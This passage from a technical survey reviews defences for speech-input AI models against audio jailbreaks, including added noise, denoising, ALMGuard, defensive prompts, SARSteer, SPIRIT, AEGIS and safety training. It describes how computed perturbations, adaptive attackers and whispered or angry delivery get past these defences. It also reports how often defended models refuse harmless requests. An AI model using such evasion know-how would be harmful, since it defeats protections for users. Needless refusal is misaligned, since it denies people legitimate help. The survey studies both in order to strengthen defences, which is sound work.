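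The harm may also be spread across several turns, none of which a classifier should block on its own. Checking the earlier conversation as well would help, but VoiceShield's 30-second window can't hold much of it. In a system such as GPT-Live, which listens while it speaks, the classifier would have to separate the user's words from the assistant's voice if the microphone picks up both. Feng and colleagues didn't test streaming systems, and the accuracy figures for AudioGuard, VoiceShield and SALMONN-Guard all come from complete recordings.

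## Cleaning, altering or re-recording the sound before the model hears it

An operator can change a recording before the model hears it, for example by adding faint noise, filtering out some frequencies or running a denoiser. A classifier, by contrast, only decides whether the model should answer. Changing the recording doesn't require retraining the model, and most methods take little computing time. They can work very well against computed changes to the sound, at least until the attacker prepares for them, but they are much less effective against whispered or angry speech.

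### Why a small change can break a computed perturbation

A ten-second recording contains 160,000 readings. Suppose a slight change to any one reading moves the model's refusal score up or down by a tiny amount $c$. Random changes mostly cancel out, so $n$ of them typically add up to about $\sqrt{n}\,c$, or $400c$ here. In a computed perturbation, the changes all move the score in the same direction and add up to $nc$, or $160{,}000c$. The computed perturbation therefore has 400 times the effect of random noise of the same strength, so it can work even when it is too faint for people to notice.

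Adding noise can weaken an attack because, in a neural network, the effect of changing one reading depends on the others. Noise alters all the readings slightly, which shrinks or reverses some of the effects the attacker was relying on. If each reading acted independently, the noise would only add a small random amount to the attacker's total. The words stay recognizable because they depend on broad patterns of energy, which people and audio encoders can follow through faint noise.

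Other treatments also destroy the fine detail. Filtering removes frequencies that the perturbation may occupy. Compression discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, and a denoiser is designed to keep only what resembles speech.

This is enough only if the attacker has not pushed the score too far below the refusal threshold. In the earlier toy example, the clean request scored 2.0 and the model refused anything above 1.5. Suppose a perturbation lowers the score by 0.55, to 1.45, and noise then removes a fifth of that reduction. The score rises to 1.56 and the model refuses again. If a stronger perturbation lowers the score by 1.0, the same noise still leaves a reduction of 0.8, so the score is 1.2 and the model answers.

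Emotion, such as anger, comes through in the pitch, loudness and timing of speech rather than in such fine detail. Faint noise doesn't hide these features, and a good denoiser is supposed to preserve them. An operator could resynthesise every request in a neutral voice, but the model would then lose the speaker's tone, much as it does in a cascade.

Processing the sound can also weaken refusals. Feng and colleagues list echo, compression and speed changes among the ordinary operations that can affect safety behaviour. Adding noise and converting between audio formats, which both resemble proposed defences, were among the changes that increased failures in the ten models they tested. Anyone who applies such a step to every recording should therefore test it on plainly spoken harmful requests as well as on attacks.

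### The noise defence in SpeechGuard

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of added noise as a defence for models that take speech directly. They built four models at Amazon from two open language models, Flan-T5 and Mistral, and recorded 15 speakers of US English reading 180 harmful questions. For recordings that had received a safe answer, they computed changes to the audio meant to produce a harmful one. They then added white noise, a steady hiss, to the attacked recordings. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was both unsafe and relevant to the question.

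| Model | No added noise | Noise at 60 dB | Noise at 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Flan-T5, first trained to transcribe | 90.9% | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Mistral, first trained to transcribe | 93.8% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Mistral, also given safety training on text | 93.9% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 60 decibels, the noise has one millionth of the power of the speech. The perturbations were about as faint, averaging 62 to 68 decibels below the speech, so noise of roughly the same strength was enough to make nearly all of them fail. One likely reason is that Peri and colleagues stopped adjusting each perturbation as soon as it drew a harmful answer, so many probably only just succeeded.

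The noise also made the models less useful. On 100 harmless questions, the best model gave helpful answers to 81 without noise, 73 with noise at 60 decibels and 69 at 30 decibels. The drop from 81 to 69 is a loss of about one helpful answer in seven, though Peri and colleagues call the effect minimal. They give no figure for noise at 24 decibels, the strongest level they used as a defence.

SpeechGPT, an older public model, also gave some harmful answers when only random noise was added to recordings, but its answers may simply have varied from one attempt to the next. Of 158 recordings that it had answered safely, 20.3% drew a relevant harmful answer in at least one of three noisy versions. With noise a thousand times weaker, the rate was 22.2%. If the noise were the main cause, the stronger noise should have produced the higher rate.

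The more demanding test used an adaptive attacker, who knew about the noise and designed the perturbation to survive it. On one of the Flan-T5 models, the attack succeeded 90.9% of the time without the defence and 68.2% against noise at 24 decibels. The average perturbation had to grow from a millionth of the power of the speech to a tenth, which made it about 25 times as powerful as the protective noise and easy for a listener to notice. Peri and colleagues also limited the attacker's computing effort and acknowledge that a more persistent attacker could succeed more often.

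Forcing an attacker to be audible helps a great deal when someone hides a command in music that plays near another person's voice assistant, because that person may notice it. When the attacker is the user, a loud hiss on the recording doesn't matter because nobody else needs to be fooled.

### What later tests of denoising found

Djanibekov and colleagues tested a standard denoiser with Qwen2-Audio as a baseline for their own defence. Among recordings with computed perturbations, the share that got a safe answer rose from 20.5% to 99.2%. Their automatic check looked for certain phrases and could count a meaningless answer as safe, so the true gain may be smaller. The attacker also hadn't designed the perturbations to survive the denoiser.

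They measured how much the processing worsens performance on ordinary recordings. The table shows Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on two parts of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and the average quality of its answers in a separate conversation test. The harder part of LibriSpeech contains speakers whom recognisers tend to transcribe less accurately.

| Treatment | Word error rate, easier speakers | Word error rate, harder speakers | Answer quality, 1 to 10 |
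|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| Denoiser | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| Weakest added noise | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| Strongest added noise | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 |

The denoiser increased transcription errors by nearly 30% in both groups. Even the weakest noise increased errors far more, and with the strongest noise the model got more than half the words wrong for the speakers who were harder to transcribe.

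Denoising may not even help a model understand noisy recordings. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SEE*, tested four denoising methods on three models, with noise ten times as powerful as the original sound. On music questions, Qwen2.5-Omni kept 76% of its clean-recording performance without denoising, but only 67% to 72% with it. The methods also reduced the models' performance on clean speech, to between 90% and 97% of the original level.

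*SEE*'s explanation is that denoisers add distortions of their own. Zhang, Tian and colleagues identified directions in the audio encoder's activity that respond to noise but hardly to clean recordings. Denoised recordings often had more of their activity along these directions than the noisy originals did. De Oliveira and colleagues found a similar effect in people, who understood noisy speech less well after denoising.

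A more selective program may do better. *Focus Then Listen* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separates speech from other sounds, predicts from the user's instruction which of the two the task needs, and mixes a new signal accordingly. This improved several models' performance at different noise levels without retraining them. For a safety filter, though, weakening the background could remove a gunshot or a scream that reveals the danger. Neither *SEE* nor *Focus Then Listen* measured refusals, so their results show how cleaning affects ordinary performance but not whether it protects against attacks.

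### How ALMGuard adds a protective pattern

Feng and colleagues distinguish removing a harmful perturbation from adding a protective one. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds a protective one, based on the idea that if a computed sound can push a model towards answering, another should be able to push it towards refusing. The paper calls this mechanism a safety shortcut. The operator adds one fixed pattern to the mel spectrogram of every recording.

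To find the pattern $\delta$, Jin and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a,x}\Big[-\sum_{j}\log P_\theta\big(y_j \mid S(a(x))+m\odot\delta,\; y_{<j}\big)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert m\odot\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $a$ is a way of attacking the model with it, $S$ computes the spectrogram, and $y$ is a standard refusal sentence. The sum is small when the model is likely to produce $y$. The mask $m$ is 1 in the frequency bands that the pattern may change and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change at any point.

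The mask is there to protect intelligibility. For each of the 128 mel bands, Jin and colleagues measured how strongly a small change affects the refusal objective ($g^s_f$) and how strongly it affects Whisper's transcription ($g^a_f$). They ranked the bands by

$$s_f=\frac{g^s_f}{g^a_f+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and usually kept the top 48. Suppose that one band has an influence of 0.6 on refusal and 0.2 on transcription, while another has 0.9 on both. The first scores about 3 and the second about 1, so the first ranks higher despite its weaker influence on refusal. The mask made a large difference on Qwen2-Audio. With the pattern in all bands, the model's word error rate rose from 6.85% to 26.85%. With the mask, it rose only to 8.70%.

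Jin and colleagues tested four models against six attacks. Three use computed sound, and three work through the wording of the request or the surrounding context. The table shows the average of their published success rates for each group and compares ALMGuard with three simpler treatments.

| Treatment | Computed sound | Wording or context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 32.9% |
| Added noise | 17.6% | 33.2% |
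| Smoothing | 25.3% | 31.5% |
| Downsampling | 24.6% | 32.0% |
| ALMGuard | 4.8% | 24.4% |

Added noise, smoothing and downsampling each cut the success of computed sounds by about half or more but had almost no effect on the other attacks. This fits the idea that these defences work by destroying fine detail. The table doesn't cover emotion or whispering, but those don't depend on fine detail either. ALMGuard worked best against computed sounds and had some effect on the other attacks, though unevenly. On Qwen2-Audio, for example, one attack based on persuasive wording succeeded with 69 of 145 requests without the defence and 67 with it.

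Attackers again did much better when they knew the defence. On LLaMA-Omni, one computed attack succeeded 78.1% of the time without a defence and 2.9% of the time against ALMGuard, but its success rate against ALMGuard rose to about two thirds when the attacker knew the protective pattern. The other defences did worse, with the attack succeeding more than 70% of the time, and preparing for smoothing even made the attack stronger. A fixed pattern is especially vulnerable because an attacker who obtains it once can prepare for every later use.

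Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the protection extends to new attacks. With $n$ training recordings and confidence $1-\alpha$, they bound the expected loss on real attacks, $R$, by the average loss in training, $\hat R$:

$$R(\delta)\le\hat R(\delta)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

ALMGuard trained its pattern on 50 requests, each in three attacked versions, so $n=150$. At 95% confidence, the last term of the bound is then 0.11, for a loss between 0 and 1. But the bound holds only for a pattern chosen without looking at the training recordings, and ALMGuard's pattern is fitted to them. The bound also assumes that the training recordings are a random sample of the attacks the model will meet, an assumption that fails when someone invents a new attack.

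### Why an independent retest found no benefit

Liao and colleagues retrained ALMGuard on their own data as a baseline for AEGIS, their defence, which changes the model internally. They tested it on Qwen2-Audio with three collections of attacks and measured over-refusal on a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Test | No defence | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|
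| AJailBench, unsafe answers | 12.55% | 13.09% |
| JALMBench, unsafe answers | 16.70% | 22.73% |
| SACRED-Bench dialogues, unsafe answers | 42.45% | 43.55% |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 36.8% | 48.8% |

The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. ALMGuard's large gains were against computed sound, while the collections in the retest also contain disguised wording, several languages and dialogues. Jin and colleagues' results on Qwen2-Audio had already shown little protection against persuasive wording, a weakness they acknowledge.

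The training data may also matter. The method produces a different pattern when fitted to different recordings, and the best number of bands varies between models. Jin and colleagues had to use all 128 bands for Qwen2.5-Omni, which lowered the model's answer quality from 7.26 to 6.02 out of 10. A setting that worked in the original study may not have suited Liao and colleagues' data. The two groups also used different automatic judges, but each group used the same judge with and without the defence, so the choice of judge is a better explanation for the different starting rates than for the lack of improvement.

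None of this easily explains why the share of unsafe answers on JALMBench rose by six percentage points. If the test used all 946 recordings in the chosen subsets, the increase is about 57 answers, which is probably too many to be due to chance. The added pattern may have led the model to answer some requests it had refused before, as other changes to the sound can.

The retrained pattern did affect Qwen2-Audio, which refused 12 percentage points more of the harmless requests but no more of the attacks. This can happen because the training objective rewards refusing harmful recordings and includes no harmless ones. Jin and colleagues checked transcription and general conversation, but neither check would reveal many refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

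The difference in results could come from the attacks or from the training. Running the original pattern on the retest's collections, and the retrained pattern on the original computed sounds, would show which. For now, there is evidence that ALMGuard works against computed sounds from an attacker who doesn't know about it, but little reason to rely on it for anything else.

### Asking the user to repeat the request

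When interference damages a recording, a second recording may still contain what the first lost. Zhang and colleagues based a guard on this idea after finding that low-frequency interference, which listeners barely noticed, could badly disrupt audio-language models.

The guard first computes how the recording's energy is spread across frequencies. If $|X[u,v]|$ is the strength of frequency $v$ in time window $u$, the share of that frequency is

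$$d[v]=\frac{\sum_u|X[u,v]|}{\sum_{w}\sum_u|X[u,w]|}.$$

The shares add up to 1, so turning up the volume doesn't change them. Zhang and colleagues first sorted clean and disturbed recordings into two clusters by their shares and labelled the cluster with more low-frequency energy as interference. The guard then assigns each new recording to the cluster with the nearer centre.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only low, middle and high frequencies, with the clean centre at (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and the interference centre at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A recording with shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is 0.51 from the clean centre and 0.14 from the interference centre, so the guard asks the user to repeat the request. The model then receives both recordings, with an instruction to rely only on content that is intelligible and consistent across them.

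Across six models, mean accuracy under interference rose from 28.5% to 46.1% when the second recording was clean. The gain was smaller if the interference continued. The guard also worked better than a filter that suppressed the low frequencies, possibly because strong interference can distort a recording in ways that a filter can't reverse.

These figures measure how well the models answered questions about audio, transcribed and translated speech, and recognised emotions. They don't measure whether the models refused harmful requests. Better understanding could help a model recognise a harmful request and refuse it, or help it give a more useful harmful answer. The guard also relies on the user wanting to be understood. An attacker can play the same altered recording twice, and an angry caller who has to repeat a question will probably still sound angry.

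### Delay and unequal treatment

Adding noise or a fixed pattern takes almost no time, and comparing a spectrum with two cluster centres is nearly as quick. Having the user repeat the request slows the conversation, since a ten-second question takes another ten seconds to ask. The guard also needs the spectrum of the whole recording, so it can't prompt for a repeat until the user has finished. A repeat can also lower accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues forced a repeat of clean recordings, most results changed little, but Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on one set of audio questions fell from 75% to 62%.

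False alarms affect some speakers more than others. With its best training data, the guard's flags were 98% to 100% correct on three of the four test sets but only 81.3% correct on RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional speech. In a test with 100 clean and 100 disturbed recordings, that precision would fit a guard that wrongly flagged 23 of the clean ones. When the training data came from a single collection of ordinary speech, the same calculation gives 66 to 69 false alarms per 100 clean recordings. The way RAVDESS was recorded may contribute, but a guard with this pattern of errors could repeatedly interrupt a frightened caller who needs help quickly.

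Adding noise also raises errors more for some speakers than for others. In Djanibekov and colleagues' test, the weakest noise raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate by 4.6 percentage points for the easier speakers and by 16 points for the harder ones. The increase could be even larger for people with unfamiliar accents or speech impairments, but it can't be estimated from these experiments because Peri and colleagues' harmful questions came only from speakers of US English, and Djanibekov and colleagues and Jin and colleagues used synthetic voices for theirs. An operator would need to measure both refusals and ordinary errors for each group of speakers before applying such a treatment to everyone.

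## Prompts, internal changes and training that make the model refuse

An operator can also make the model more inclined to refuse, without changing the recording. The easiest way is to give it a written instruction. Developers have also tried altering the model's hidden states while it runs and training it on new examples. Some of these measures nearly eliminate harmful answers in their developers' tests, but they can also make the model refuse ordinary questions. Estimates of how often this happens vary enormously.

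### A defensive system prompt

Feng and colleagues instructed their ten open models to refuse requests for practical help with harmful acts but to answer harmless questions about sensitive subjects. The instruction reduced the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one of 20 speaking styles and languages from 45.8% to 9.8%. For requests that drew one under at least one of 20 signal changes, the share fell from 22.3% to 2.2%. VoiceShield, the separate classifier, had lowered both figures far less. But the instructed models also refused 46.1% of the harmless requests, up from 17.1%.

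The averages hide large differences between models. Each cell below gives the rate without the instruction and then with it.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Any of 20 speaking styles | Any of 20 signal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDashengLM | 5% → 14% | 60% → 23% | 37% → 7% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 14% → 26% | 44% → 13% | 3% → 2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 25% → 40% | 24% → 4% | 1% → 0% |
| Voxtral Small | 1% → 51% | 66% → 5% | 40% → 2% |
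| Audio Flamingo 3 | 6% → 53% | 55% → 1% | 62% → 1% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 56% → 75% | 12% → 22% | 6% → 2% |

An operator can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will help another. MiDashengLM became considerably safer but refused nine more of every 100 harmless requests. Voxtral Small and Audio Flamingo 3 became even safer, but they refused about half of the harmless requests. MOSS-Audio 4B refused more harmless requests, and its failures across speaking styles also increased.

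The instruction takes almost no computing time. It shortened the average wait for a refusal from 2.8 to 2.4 seconds because the refusals were shorter. But only 2 of the 200 harmful and harmless requests got an answer from all ten models with the instruction, compared with 23 without it.

The earlier toy example shows why a general push towards refusal can also block harmless requests. The model refuses when the score $0.6x+0.8y$ exceeds 1.5, and a harmful request in altered speech scores 1.36. Lowering the threshold to 1.3 would make the model refuse it. But a harmless question on a sensitive subject, with $x=1$ and plain speech ($y=1$), scores 1.4, so the model would refuse that too. No threshold can stop the harmful request and let the harmless one through, because the harmless one scores higher. A defence has to change the scores themselves or push only some requests towards refusal.

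A defensive prompt can make a model refuse many more harmless requests while barely changing its refusal rate on general tests. Lin and colleagues adapted two defensive prompts from image models to Qwen2-Audio. The stronger one raised refusals of harmful spoken requests from 62% to 90%, but it also raised refusals of similarly worded harmless ones from 21.6% to 63.6%. On AirBench, a general test of audio conversation, the same prompt raised refusals only from 1.2% to 2.6%.

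A defensive prompt doesn't always reduce harmful answers. When Liao and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio one, the rate of unsafe answers fell on two collections of attacks but rose from 16.7% to 27.0% on a third, JALMBench.

### Steering the hidden states with SARSteer

SARSteer, the defence that Lin and colleagues propose, turns the effect of a written refusal into a vector. They ran the model on harmful spoken requests twice, once with the usual typed instruction and once with "I cannot assist with that" added to it. At each layer, they took the average hidden state for each version and subtracted one from the other:

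$$v=\mu_{\text{with refusal text}}-\mu_{\text{without}}$$

Adding $v$ to the hidden states makes refusal more likely, but for harmless requests as well. To limit this, Lin and colleagues collected hidden states from harmless spoken requests and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which those states vary most. SARSteer removes the part of $v$ that lies along these directions and adds the rest:

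$$v_\perp=(I-UU^\top)\,v,\qquad h'=h+\alpha v_\perp$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions for harmless speech (ten by default), and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. For example, if $v=(2,1)$ and $U$ has the single column $(0.6,0.8)$, the part of $v$ along that direction is $(1.2,1.6)$, and removing it leaves $v_\perp=(0.8,-0.6)$. The method needs 100 harmful and 100 harmless recordings, but no retraining.

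SARSteer adds the same vector to every request, so it isn't obvious why it should spare harmless ones. If refusal depended on a simple weighted sum of the hidden state, every request's refusal score would rise by the same amount. Lin and colleagues argue that the weights effectively differ between harmful and harmless requests. They check this by measuring how closely the vector aligns with each hidden state, and the alignment is somewhat higher on average for harmful requests. But in their own formula, that alignment doesn't determine the change in score, so the evidence for selectivity has to come from how the models behave.

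They summarise behaviour with a balanced refusal rate,

$$\mathrm{BRR}=\frac{1+R_{\text{harmful}}-R_{\text{harmless}}}{2},$$

where each $R$ is the share of requests refused. The gap between the two refusal rates is therefore $2\,\mathrm{BRR}-1$. A gap of 100 points means that the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one. A model that refuses everything has a gap of zero.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Gap between refusal rates, in points |
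|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% → 10.8% | 40.4 → 59.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% → 10.0% | 22.8 → 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% → 31.2% | 43.6 → 60.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% → 5.2% | 90.6 → 88.0 |
| Voxtral Mini | 34.0% → 30.0% | 42.8 → 38.4 |
| MiDashengLM | 12.8% → 0.0% | 14.4 → 6.4 |

SARSteer clearly helped the first three models. It had very little effect on Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral Mini, and the published rates imply that both refused slightly fewer harmful requests with it. MiDashengLM gave no unsafe answers, but it refused harmful and harmless requests at similar rates.

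Lin and colleagues used a direction derived from text because two directions derived from speech had backfired. One ran from harmful requests to harmless ones, and adding it raised Qwen2-Audio's unsafe answers from 51.6% to 84.0%. They blame the way speech separates inside the model. A simpler explanation is that adding this direction pushed harmful requests towards harmless ones, so the model treated them as harmless. Foo and Lee made Qwen2.5-Omni more inclined to refuse by pushing the opposite way. Adding Lin and colleagues' other speech-derived direction raised unsafe answers to 90.8%, which is harder to explain because that direction ran from requests the model had answered to requests it had refused.

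There is some evidence that SARSteer works on altered speech. It lowered Qwen2-Audio's rate of unsafe answers from 27.2% to 7.2% on speech with added noise, and from 24.4% to 6.0% on speech with computed changes. The test with accents, emphasis and laughter provides almost no evidence about the defence, because the undefended model hardly ever failed it.

### Replacing or silencing sensitive neurons

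SPIRIT, by Djanibekov and colleagues, targets the neurons that respond most strongly to a computed change in the audio. For neuron $i$, it compares the activation $A_i$ on the altered recording $\tilde x$ with the activation on a clean copy $x$, averaged over $L$ positions:

$$\Delta A_i=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\big|A_i(\tilde x_n)-A_i(x_n)\big|$$

If a neuron's activations are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 on the clean copy and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 on the altered one, its sensitivity is $(0.7+0.1+0.6)/3\approx0.47$. SPIRIT ranks the neurons by sensitivity and changes only the top few per cent. It can replace their activations with the clean ones, set them to zero, or add a constant.

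The table shows Qwen2-Audio's results on recordings altered to draw harmful answers, and the quality of its answers in ordinary conversation.

| Treatment | Safe answers | Answer quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 |
| Denoiser alone | 99.2% | 6.28 |
| Replace 5% of neurons in the language model | 96.3% | 6.80 |
| Replace 20% in the language model | 99.1% | 6.83 |
| Silence 20% in the language model | 90.4% | 5.64 |
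| Replace 5% in the audio encoder | 99.3% | 6.49 |
| Add a constant to 0.1% in the audio encoder | 100.0% | 5.97 |

The perfect score in the last row is not evidence of safety, because the automatic check counts gibberish as safe and the model with that treatment got 86% of the words wrong when it transcribed clear speech. Replacing activations in the language model looks much better, since it blocks nearly all the attacks without lowering answer quality.

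However, the two columns describe different systems. Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement activations from the true clean recording for the safety test, but from a denoised recording for the quality test, because an operator never has the clean original. Denoised activations would probably also protect the model, since the denoiser alone scored 99.2%, but the published safety figures don't cover this case.

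*Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), an account from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, recommends intervening in the language model and switching the defence on when the risk is high. This would limit the extra computation, since the defence takes about three times the normal amount. A good denoiser doesn't change how the words are spoken, so SPIRIT has no clean copy to work from when speech is whispered or angry.

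### How AEGIS decides when to intervene

AEGIS, by Liao and colleagues, tries to push only dangerous requests towards refusal. It builds on the risk-to-refusal gap, their finding that signs of harm are readable in the hidden states even when the model doesn't refuse. A small network called the gate reads the hidden state $h_{\text{mid}}$ at the last input position in a middle layer and turns it into a risk score:

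$$g=\sigma\big(f(h_{\text{mid}})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. If the score passes a threshold, small trained adapters change the hidden states in later layers:

$$h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha\, g\, B_\ell A_\ell h_\ell$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ compresses the hidden state to a short vector and $B_\ell$ expands it again, so training involves relatively few weights. The original model does not change. If $B_\ell A_\ell h_\ell$ has length 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a risk score of 0.9 moves the hidden state by 4.5 and a score of 0.6 moves it by 3. AEGIS then raises $\alpha$ until the model meets a preset criterion for refusal.

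Liao and colleagues train the gate and adapters together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\mathrm{BCE}(g,z)+0.01\,g.$$

The first term rewards the desired answer. The second, binary cross-entropy, rewards a risk score close to the label $z$, which is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The last is a small penalty for opening the gate needlessly.

Liao and colleagues' training cut the average unsafe-response rate across six models and three collections of attacks from 17.9% to 0.4% when the training data included examples from the collection used in the test. The rate was 2.6% when they left that collection out, and that figure is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar attacks. Some models did much worse than this average. Voxtral Small still gave unsafe answers to 13.2% of the JALMBench recordings, down from 22.8%.

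On a spoken version of XSTest, over-refusal rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points in the first setting and 6.9 in the second. In Gemma 4, it roughly doubled in the first setting, from 10.8% to 21.2%. The gate limits this increase. When Liao and colleagues removed the gate from Qwen2-Audio and left the adapters on for every request, over-refusal rose by 21.9 points instead of 5.3, with little change in safety.

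Like the probes, the gate may respond to unusual sound as well as harmful content. It might then refuse a harmless question from someone whispering or standing next to a road, and a test that uses only plain synthetic speech wouldn't reveal these refusals.

Liao and colleagues also compared AEGIS with other defences on Qwen2-Audio. The table gives the rate of unsafe responses under each defence. AEGIS was not trained on the collection used in this comparison.

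| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench dialogues | Change in over-refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | – |
| Defensive prompt | 9.73% | 26.96% | 33.94% | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.43% | 6.13% | 26.91% | +41.6 |
| AEGIS | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | +5.3 |

Qwen2-Audio refused 36.8% of the harmless requests without SARSteer and 78.4% with it. In Lin and colleagues' own test, the gap of 59.9 points means it refused at most about 40% with SARSteer. XSTest may be harder than that test. Liao and colleagues also refitted SARSteer to their own data, and the directions it protects depend on the harmless examples it receives. Lin and colleagues had paired each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one, while Liao and colleagues included general everyday instructions.

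AEGIS performs far better in the comparison, but its developers ran the whole comparison themselves and used only one model. Their result is reason enough to measure SARSteer's over-refusal before using it, but it doesn't show that the same ranking would hold for other models.

### Training on spoken requests

If refusals fail because safety training included too little speech, the obvious remedy is to add spoken examples. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of doing this on three generations of Qwen audio models in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*. They converted typed requests into synthetic American English speech and trained the language model but not the audio encoder.

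Ordinary fine-tuning on complete answers could make a model less safe. After training on 1,400 spoken questions with safe written answers, Qwen2.5-Omni gave unsafe answers to 34.0% of harmful questions, up from 10.0%. Another version of the training taught the models to break off a harmful answer and refuse. It lowered the rate of unsafe answers for Qwen-Audio, the oldest model, from 56.7% to 0.3%, but the model then refused 85.5% of harmless questions.

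The choice of harmless examples also made a large difference to over-refusal. In one pair of experiments, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio on only the first token of each answer, using 700 harmful questions and 700 harmless ones. The over-refusal rate was 16.6% when the harmless questions were chosen at random. It fell to 10.1% when each harmless question was a harmful one with a few words changed, and the model was almost as safe as with the random questions. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them.

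In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose that text models can learn to refuse in response to harmless phrases as well as harmful ones, because harmful training requests contain both. If "How do I teach my dog to" appears only before refusals in training, it may trigger refusals itself. If it also appears before normal answers, the model has to rely on the words that differ between the requests.

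Yang and colleagues' main method, representation reshaping, trains the hidden states directly instead of the answers. They first ordered the model in writing to refuse harmful spoken questions, and measured how its final hidden state then differed, on average, from its state for harmless questions. From that difference they kept only the coordinates that most favoured "I" as the first token, as in "I'm sorry". This gives a safety vector $\Delta$ and a target for each recording $d$:

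$$t(d)=\begin{cases}h_0(d)+\Delta & \text{if } d \text{ is harmful}\\ h_0(d)-\Delta & \text{if } d \text{ is harmless}\end{cases}$$

where $h_0$ is the original model's hidden state. Training then minimises

$$\sum_d\lVert h_\theta(d)-t(d)\rVert^2+\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

The first part moves harmful and harmless questions in opposite directions. The second keeps the new weights $\theta$ close to the original weights $\theta_0$ so that the model doesn't lose other abilities. Training took about 35 minutes on two graphics processors.

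| Model | Unsafe answers to spoken questions | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7% → 7.5% | 1.1% → 2.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1% → 5.9% | 1.3% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0% → 2.1% | 1.7% → 2.2% |

These results are good, but the test used only plain harmful questions, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on the audio may still work. Two retests on Qwen2-Audio were discouraging. Lin and colleagues trained the method on their 100-sample set and saw unsafe answers rise from 27.5% to 38.4% on one collection and stay about the same on another, and they suggest that the method needs more data. Liao and colleagues saw small improvements on two collections of attacks, but on JALMBench unsafe answers rose from 16.7% to 26.3%, and over-refusal rose by 11.3 points. Reshaping seems to restore the model's refusals of harmful requests in plain speech, but not much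 beyond that.

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered audio more directly. In general form, it looks for weights that work well even under the worst small change $\delta$ to a recording $a$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_\theta(a+\delta)\Big]$$

Here the loss $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is low when the model refuses a harmful request. According to Feng and colleagues, Alexos and colleagues (2025) applied this training to a model that combines a speech encoder with Flan-T5, using synthetic harmful recordings, and the model became safer than it did with standard safety training. But the limit $\epsilon$ keeps the changes small, and a whisper differs from plain speech by far more than that, so there is no particular reason to expect this kind of training to help with changes in delivery.

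Recording or synthesising all this speech costs money, and *SEA* (2025) proposes training without it. Its method creates artificial embeddings that stand in for the output of an audio or image encoder, then uses them with text to train the model to refuse. This improved safety in models for images, video and speech, but Yang and colleagues point out that it also worsened performance in spoken conversation. An artificial embedding that represents only a request's meaning would also give the model no practice with angry or hurried speech.

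### Why the costs are hard to compare

Published over-refusal rates vary widely, even for the same model. Without any added defence, Qwen2-Audio refused 1.3% of harmless requests in Yang and colleagues' test, 21.6% in Lin and colleagues' and 36.8% in Liao and colleagues'. Much of this variation must come from which requests each test used.

The studies also count refusals differently. Feng and colleagues used a language model as judge and checked it against human annotators. Lin and colleagues searched for set phrases, including "avoid" and "it's important to note", which many helpful answers contain. So a rise of 0.9 points in one study and 6.3 in another doesn't show that the first defence causes fewer unnecessary refusals.

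Summary scores can also understate the effect of over-refusal in practice. The balanced refusal rate gives a percentage point of harmless requests the same weight as a percentage point of harmful ones, but a real service receives far more harmless requests. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful. Suppose that 1,000 of the harmless ones touch on sensitive subjects. If AEGIS performed as it did on unfamiliar attacks, it would prevent about 15 harmful answers and cause about 69 needless refusals. If Feng and colleagues' prompt performed as it did in its own tests, it would prevent about 18 harmful answers and cause 290 needless refusals. Whether either defence is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful answers are.

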